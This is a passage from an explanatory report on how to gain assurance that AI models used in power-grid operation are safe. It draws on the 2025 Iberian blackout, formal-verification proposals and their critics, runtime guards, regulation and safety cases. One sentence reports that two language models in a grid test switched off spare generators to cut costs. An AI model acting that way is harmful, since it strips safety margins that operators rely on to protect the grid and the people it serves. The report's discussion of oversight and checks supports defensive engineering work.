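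According to pv magazine, distribution companies also had no production data for generators below 1 MW, which are mostly rooftop solar, and such gaps left some disconnections unexplained. The grid's layout was also changing quickly. By Rouco's figures, about 35% of the 400 kV network in central and southern Spain, measured by length, was out of service at 9:00, mostly to control voltage. Operators then reconnected 11 lines between 12:00 and 12:30, so a proof for the 9:00 layout would not have applied to the grid that collapsed.

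Operators follow some limits by habit without writing them down. After the blackout, the operator kept more gas-fired units running in Andalusia. Five were running there on 30 April, and Rouco calculates that the same schedule would have raised the margin on 28 April from 1,268 to 2,758 MW. A cost-minimising program without this rule would switch those units off, just as two of the language models in the AgentiGrid test switched off spare generators.

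People may also know that a rule is wrong before they can change it. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) says that the Spanish operator had already identified the lack of voltage control by renewable plants and was waiting for regulatory approval to change the requirements. Until the change was approved, even a program that enforced the written rules perfectly would not have corrected this problem.

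### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want developers to make such assumptions explicit. Their paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describes a family of methods with three components:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI system meets the specification according to the world model.

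For a grid, the world model would include the AC equations, the protection settings and each generator's response, and the specification would contain the limits. The guarantee can be a probability, such as a bound on the chance of an overload, and the world model can represent uncertainty about how the world works. The proposal covers far more than infrastructure, and a grid is one of the easier cases because engineers already have good equations for most of its parts.

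Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues against relying on formal verification in the physical world. A proof about symbols applies to a machine only as far as the symbols describe that machine. In Dickson's view, many of the most serious threats involve systems, such as human biology, that are too complex to model precisely enough. Even with a good model, someone has to measure the starting conditions accurately and keep inspecting the equipment to make sure it still matches the model.

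Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, replied in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She accepts that a guarantee is only as good as its world model, but argues that this does not make it worthless, since engineers already certify bridges and aircraft with imperfect models. Instead of predicting everything, a model can be deliberately pessimistic about what it leaves out, as long as the resulting bound is still useful.

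The blackout supports parts of both arguments. The link between reactive power and voltage is textbook physics. Bialek attributes the collapse to overlooked interactions between oscillations and voltage control, and warns that power electronics are introducing effects that engineers understand poorly. Predicting the cascade would have required knowing the true settings of many relays and the behaviour of rooftop inverters that nobody was monitoring, which is Dickson's point about measurement and inspection.

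Albustami and Taha's method is an example of the pessimistic reply. It uses bounds where a relay's setting is uncertain, and it returns an inconclusive result for a plant whose data are too poor. This avoids false assurance, but an operator who gets that result for hundreds of plants still has to decide how to run the grid.

### What Safeguarded AI has produced

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme based on these ideas, and Dalrymple has led it. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* states the programme's goal as quantitative guarantees for code, control systems and models that AI produces, and names energy grid balancing as one possible demonstration.

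The programme's main grid project is at Oxford. Power Systems Architecture Lab's *ARIA SAGEflex* describes a plan to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries with multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many programs learn to act together. The lab says the lack of safety guarantees keeps grid operators from adopting this technique. The University of Oxford (2025) said in its funding announcement that the project aims to make operators confident enough to use it.

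These are aims, and as of 2026 the programme does not appear to have demonstrated a guarantee on a working grid. In May 2026, ARIA revised its plan to focus on general tools for writing and checking specifications and proofs, and to apply them to cybersecurity. Its revised thesis still lists grid balancing as a use that could benefit. The thesis also cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, which was estimated to take a person 2 to 17 weeks.

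Software is a better starting point than a grid. A program's code is already a formal object, so a model of it differs much less from the real system. Success with software would show that AI can make proofs easier to produce, but not whether engineers can write an adequate model of the Spanish grid.

### How each approach fails when the limit is wrong

Suppose the specification rates the town's line at 70 MW, but in hot weather the line can carry only 66 MW. All five approaches miss the overload but differ in what they do next.

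| Source of the guarantee | What happens at a demand of 110 MW |
|---|---|
| Limits built into the model | The model can return 70 MW, and often will, because the cheapest answer is at the limit. |
| Proof about the trained model | The proof stays valid. It now shows that the overload is at most 4 MW. |
| Runtime guard | The guard passes 70 MW. Engineers can lower its limit without retraining the model. |
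| Bound on the error rate | A flow of 69 MW counts as a success, so the reported error rate stays low. |
| Solver checking a language model | The solver returns 70 MW. The language model may also write a different limit next time. |

When a written limit is too high, exact enforcement can make violations of the real limit more frequent. A less accurate model's answers scatter around the written limit, while an exact model's answers land on it whenever power is cheap on the far side of the line. Preventive learning, which trains a network on tightened limits, would happen to help here, because a network trained to a 66 MW limit leaves room for errors in the line's rating as well as its own.

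The approaches differ more when the limit is right but the model of the system is wrong. An error-rate bound calibrated on measured flows includes the DC equations' errors in its margin, because calibration compares predictions with what happened. If the calibration cases come from a DC simulation, the margin leaves those errors out. A guard that reads real voltages can correct itself at the next step, provided that the meters are accurate and the fault develops slowly enough. A proof or a built-in layer uses no grid measurements unless engineers add them.

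A model trained on operators' past decisions may learn rules that nobody wrote down. If operators always kept five gas units running in the south, for example, the model may learn to do the same. But it may stop doing so in unfamiliar conditions, and a check against the specification would not detect the change.

### What would show that a specification is adequate

Engineers can look for evidence that a specification leaves something out, though no test can prove that it lists everything that matters. The most direct evidence comes from past incidents. Proposed limits for Spain's grid should flag its state at 12:30 on 28 April, and also on 22 and 24 April, when voltages at some substations moved by tens of kilovolts within minutes. If the limits also flagged most ordinary days, operators would soon ignore them. Rouco found that a measure of how fast the voltage changes identified all three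 days, while the voltage curves alone were hard to interpret.

Ordinary operation also provides evidence. The official panel recommends that operators investigate every unexpected generator trip, even when it does no harm. Each one means that a plant disconnected under conditions in which the model predicted it would stay connected. If unexpected trips become rare over several years, including periods of stress and changes in layout, there is more reason to trust the model.

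Engineers can also test the assumptions by checking relay settings at the plants and measuring how generators respond to a change in voltage. Such tests would have found some of the Spanish faults before the blackout, and they require no AI or formal proof. A good next test of Albustami and Taha's method would be to run it on the recorded Spanish data, using only what the control room had at 12:30. If it flagged the Granada transformer, or reported that the data were insufficient to call the surrounding plants safe, the operator would have had more than two minutes' warning, which the existing checks did not provide.

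## What operators and regulators accept as evidence

Some researchers want a formal guarantee before an operator relies on a model, because tests can't cover every condition and rare conditions cause the worst failures. Others would accept tests, human review and gradual introduction, as engineers do for most software. The main government guidance on AI in industrial plants and the EU's AI Act both call for testing, records and human oversight, but neither requires a formal proof.

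### Guidance for plants and networks

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partner agencies covers operational technology, the systems that monitor or control physical equipment. It is voluntary. These are its main recommendations on evidence and control:

| Subject | What the agencies recommend |
|---|---|
| Testing | Start on dedicated test equipment, then use realistic systems outside production, and only then test in production. |
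| Errors | Know how often to expect false alarms and missed problems, and compare false alarms with the number of real problems. |
| Fallback | Set thresholds at which the plant returns to a non-AI system. |
| Human control | Limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. |
| Records | Log the AI's inputs and outputs under an identity of its own. |
| Failure planning | Add the AI's failures, and ways to bypass it, to existing safety procedures. |
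| Vendors | Ask vendors to disclose signs that their AI can give improper advice. |

Comparing false alarms with real problems matters because real problems are rare. Suppose a screening model examines 10,000 outages a day, of which 10 are dangerous. If it catches all 10 but also flags 1% of the safe ones, operators get about 100 false alarms for 10 real ones. The agencies warn that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further mistakes.

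The agencies are firmest about language models, which they write "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments, partly because the models hallucinate. Setting up a planning study for a solver is not in itself a safety decision, but choosing which outages to leave unchecked is much closer to one.

The guidance leaves operators to choose their own error rates and fallback thresholds. A threshold that looks cautious can still trigger the fallback too late, as in the water tank example. Choosing one therefore requires the same calculation as setting a safety envelope.

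The agencies also acknowledge that international technical standards for AI are mostly designed for office and business computing, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards of industrial plants. They consider it an open question whether tools that explain a model's decisions are good enough for this use.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if its provider intends it as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The duties for these systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Systems already on the market by then have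 a grace period that generally lasts until their design changes significantly.

The postponed requirements include several that bear on evidence:

- **Article 9** requires a risk-management process and tests against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider defines in advance.
- **Articles 10 to 12** cover the quality of the data, technical documentation and automatic logs.
- **Article 13** requires instructions that state the system's accuracy and known limitations.
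- **Article 14** requires a design that lets people understand the system's output, override it and stop the system.
- **Article 15** requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as one way to achieve robustness.

A provider could offer a formal proof as evidence of robustness, but none of these articles requires one. A bound on the error rate fits the wording of Article 9 more closely. For infrastructure systems, the Act also lets providers assess their own compliance without an independent body. The strength of the evidence will therefore depend heavily on the thresholds providers choose.

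Many of the models that analyse critical systems may fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk rules. *Recital 55* describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives the example of an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, calls the conditions "a narrow gateway" to high-risk status.

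By this definition, a model that disconnects the town's line when the line overheats is probably a safety component. A surrogate that proposes the cheapest dispatch probably is not, although a wrong proposal could overload the same line. A model for N-1 screening is harder to classify because it both helps protect the grid and produces results that operators need for everyday decisions.

### Aviation

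Formal methods have a clearer role in aviation, where standards already let developers of conventional flight software replace some tests with mathematical analysis. For machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) developed the idea of "learning assurance", which means evidence that the developer controlled the data, the training and the verification of the trained model. EASA's 2024 guidance, which covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, treats formal methods as one way to show that a network is robust but does not require them for approval. In a joint study published in 2023, EASA and Collins Aerospace applied these methods to a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings.

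*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amends the EU's civil aviation law as well as the AI Act. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* points out that the aviation amendment determines how the EU regulates AI in aircraft.

Bak and Tran found near-collisions with the ACAS Xu networks, so a proof about a network's individual outputs can be only part of the evidence for approval.

### The power industry's own framework

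US utilities are trying to agree on a common form of evidence. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) has launched an initiative called SAFERai.power to assess AI systems before utilities use them in operations. According to the trade magazine T&D World, it will produce:

- a risk framework that covers failure modes, levels of autonomy, guardrails and tiers of use;
- evidence packages, which are templates for vendors and utilities to document an AI system's risks;
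- an open-source toolkit whose assessments vary with the use of the system.

The more than 25 founding members include the grid operators MISO and PJM, many utilities, and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability. A template these organisations accept could influence what vendors test. Microsoft and NVIDIA are also members, so companies that sell AI technology will help design the assessment. Their technical knowledge is useful, but they also have an interest in requirements their products can meet.

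The value of an evidence package will depend on what its template requires. A vendor could fill in a form about accuracy and explainability without stating how often, or by how much, its model's outputs exceed a line limit. A useful template would require vendors to state the exact range of inputs, the limits covered, the largest violation found, any proven upper bound on violations, and what happens when no feasible answer exists.

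### What the US grid projects have published

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. By October 2026 it had 297 projects, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) describes the mission's grid tools as meant to help manage operations, speed up studies of new grid connections and support operators in real time.

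The awards fund research, and the first phase aims to find promising approaches and evaluate them rigorously, according to the National Laboratory of the Rockies' *NLR Awarded 12 Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). For example, a team led by Arizona State University will build a planning tool that assesses thousands of scenarios for demand, technology and extreme weather (T&D World, *DOE Selects ASU to Lead Genesis Mission Project for Grid Resilience Initiative*).

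The largest simulation target comes from Brookhaven National Laboratory, which leads a three-year, $14.2 million project to develop a general-purpose model of the grid. *Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid* gives the goal as simulating a billion scenarios in 24 hours, or about 11,600 per second. At that rate, a model that was wrong in 0.1% of scenarios would give a million wrong answers a day. The announcement describes a plan and contains no measurements of errors or violations.

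Brookhaven's GridSearch system uses a model of this kind to find places where a data centre could connect to the grid. In R&D World's *As U.S. power demand surges, Brookhaven taps AWS*, the lab's chief AI scientist, Hendrik Hamann, says the system achieved speedups of up to 1,000-fold and can finish in minutes studies that used to take months. He also describes its predictions as accurate and robust, but the article gives no error rates, violation rates or test conditions.

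Some errors in GridSearch are tolerable because it only produces a shortlist. A conventional study can reject a wrongly recommended location before anyone builds a connection, and if GridSearch wrongly excludes a location, the developer may pay more for another site. In N-1 screening, by contrast, an outage that the model wrongly excludes goes unchecked and may overload the grid. Success with GridSearch would therefore be weak evidence that a similar model is safe for screening outages.

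In Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026), officials also say that AI tools are already helping to find vulnerabilities in the grid. Stronger evidence would be a count of the vulnerabilities the tools found that engineers had missed, and of those the tools missed.

None of these announcements describes a learned model that a grid operator relies on under a formal guarantee, though such a system could exist without being announced. The strongest published trial of a guard on real equipment is still the X-62 flight test, in which a human pilot stood in for the unverified controller. The grid results with measured violations, including those of Giraud, Chen, Klamkin, Manoharan and their colleagues, come from simulations.

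### Surviving a wrong answer

Saman Zonouz of Georgia Tech, who helped plan a National Academies workshop on AI in the electricity system, thinks operators should worry less about proving a model right and more about withstanding its errors. In Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026), he says that "the right frame is resilience", meaning a grid that keeps operating safely when an AI system fails or an attacker takes it over. His laboratory has shown in several studies that false data can mislead AI systems.

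Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that infrastructure owners are adopting AI faster than they can protect against its risks. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and created security problems they still struggle with. They want safeguards now, before AI becomes so embedded in infrastructure that mistakes are too expensive to reverse.

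Their warning also weakens the case for relying on human review, because they expect AI to replace some human labour and leave people fewer opportunities to intervene in real time. CISA and its partners also warn that staff who depend on AI may lose the skills to run a plant without it. Human review is a useful safeguard only while the reviewer has the time, information and practice to challenge the model's output.

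The paper may overstate how much grids already depend on AI. It describes AI as becoming essential to managing the energy grid, but the Genesis projects are mostly still research. But if dependence is still low, safeguards are easier to add, which supports the argument for acting early.

A utility can test resilience by inserting deliberately wrong proposals into a control-room exercise, such as 78 and 40 MW for the town, and counting how many the guard and the staff catch. Some of the errors should look reasonable, because a model that stops responding is much easier to notice than one that leaves a ramping limit out of its calculation.

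### Combining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. It lets engineers match each claim to the method that can support it. Suppose the town wants to use a surrogate that proposes a dispatch every five minutes. Its safety case could combine the following evidence:

| Evidence | Claim it can support | What would undermine the claim |
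|---|---|---|
| Built-in limit or proof | For every demand from 0 to 130 MW, the proposed remote output is at most 70 MW. | The line's real limit is lower, or engineers change the model. |
| Runtime guard | No proposal that breaks a limit in the guard's simulation reaches the equipment. | A meter is wrong, a rule is missing or the fallback is too slow. |
| Statistics | In conditions like last year's, demand exceeds the forecast by more than the margin in at most 5% of cases on average. | Conditions change. |
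| Human review | The limits and assumptions match the site, and staff can run it without the model. | The reviewers lack the time or information to find mistakes. |

The argument has to connect these claims. The proof assumes the line's 70 MW rating is correct, so someone has to check that rating. The guard needs a demand forecast to check the local plant's ramping limit, and the statistics show how much margin to add to that forecast.

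Engineers can multiply the failure rates of these safeguards only if the failures are independent. Suppose the surrogate proposes an unsafe dispatch in 1% of cases and the guard misses 1% of unsafe proposals. With independent failures, about 10 of the year's 105,120 dispatches will be unsafe. But if a faulty meter causes all the surrogate's errors and also misleads the guard, the number could be as high as 1,050. A human reviewer who sees the same reading may miss the unsafe dispatches too. Separate meters and an independently written guard would make the lower figure more credible.

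The same numbers show the limits of testing alone. Suppose the town will accept one unsafe dispatch a year. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher, it would need about 315,000 independent test cases without a failure. Running the surrogate alongside the old solver, without acting on the surrogate's answers, would take three years to produce that many cases, and they would provide less evidence than independent ones because consecutive dispatches are similar. A simulator could produce 315,000 cases much sooner, but they would cover only the conditions engineers thought to simulate. The town would also need new tests each time the surrogate was retrained.

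Operators and regulators need far less evidence about the model when each answer is checked. A guard can check the town's dispatch long before the next one is due, so a formal guarantee for the surrogate would add little safety.

A guarantee for the model itself matters more when nobody can check its answers in time, as with fast controllers, or when the model decides which cases get no further review, as in N-1 screening. Without a proof, engineers can put a guard around the controller and audit the outages that the screening model would skip.
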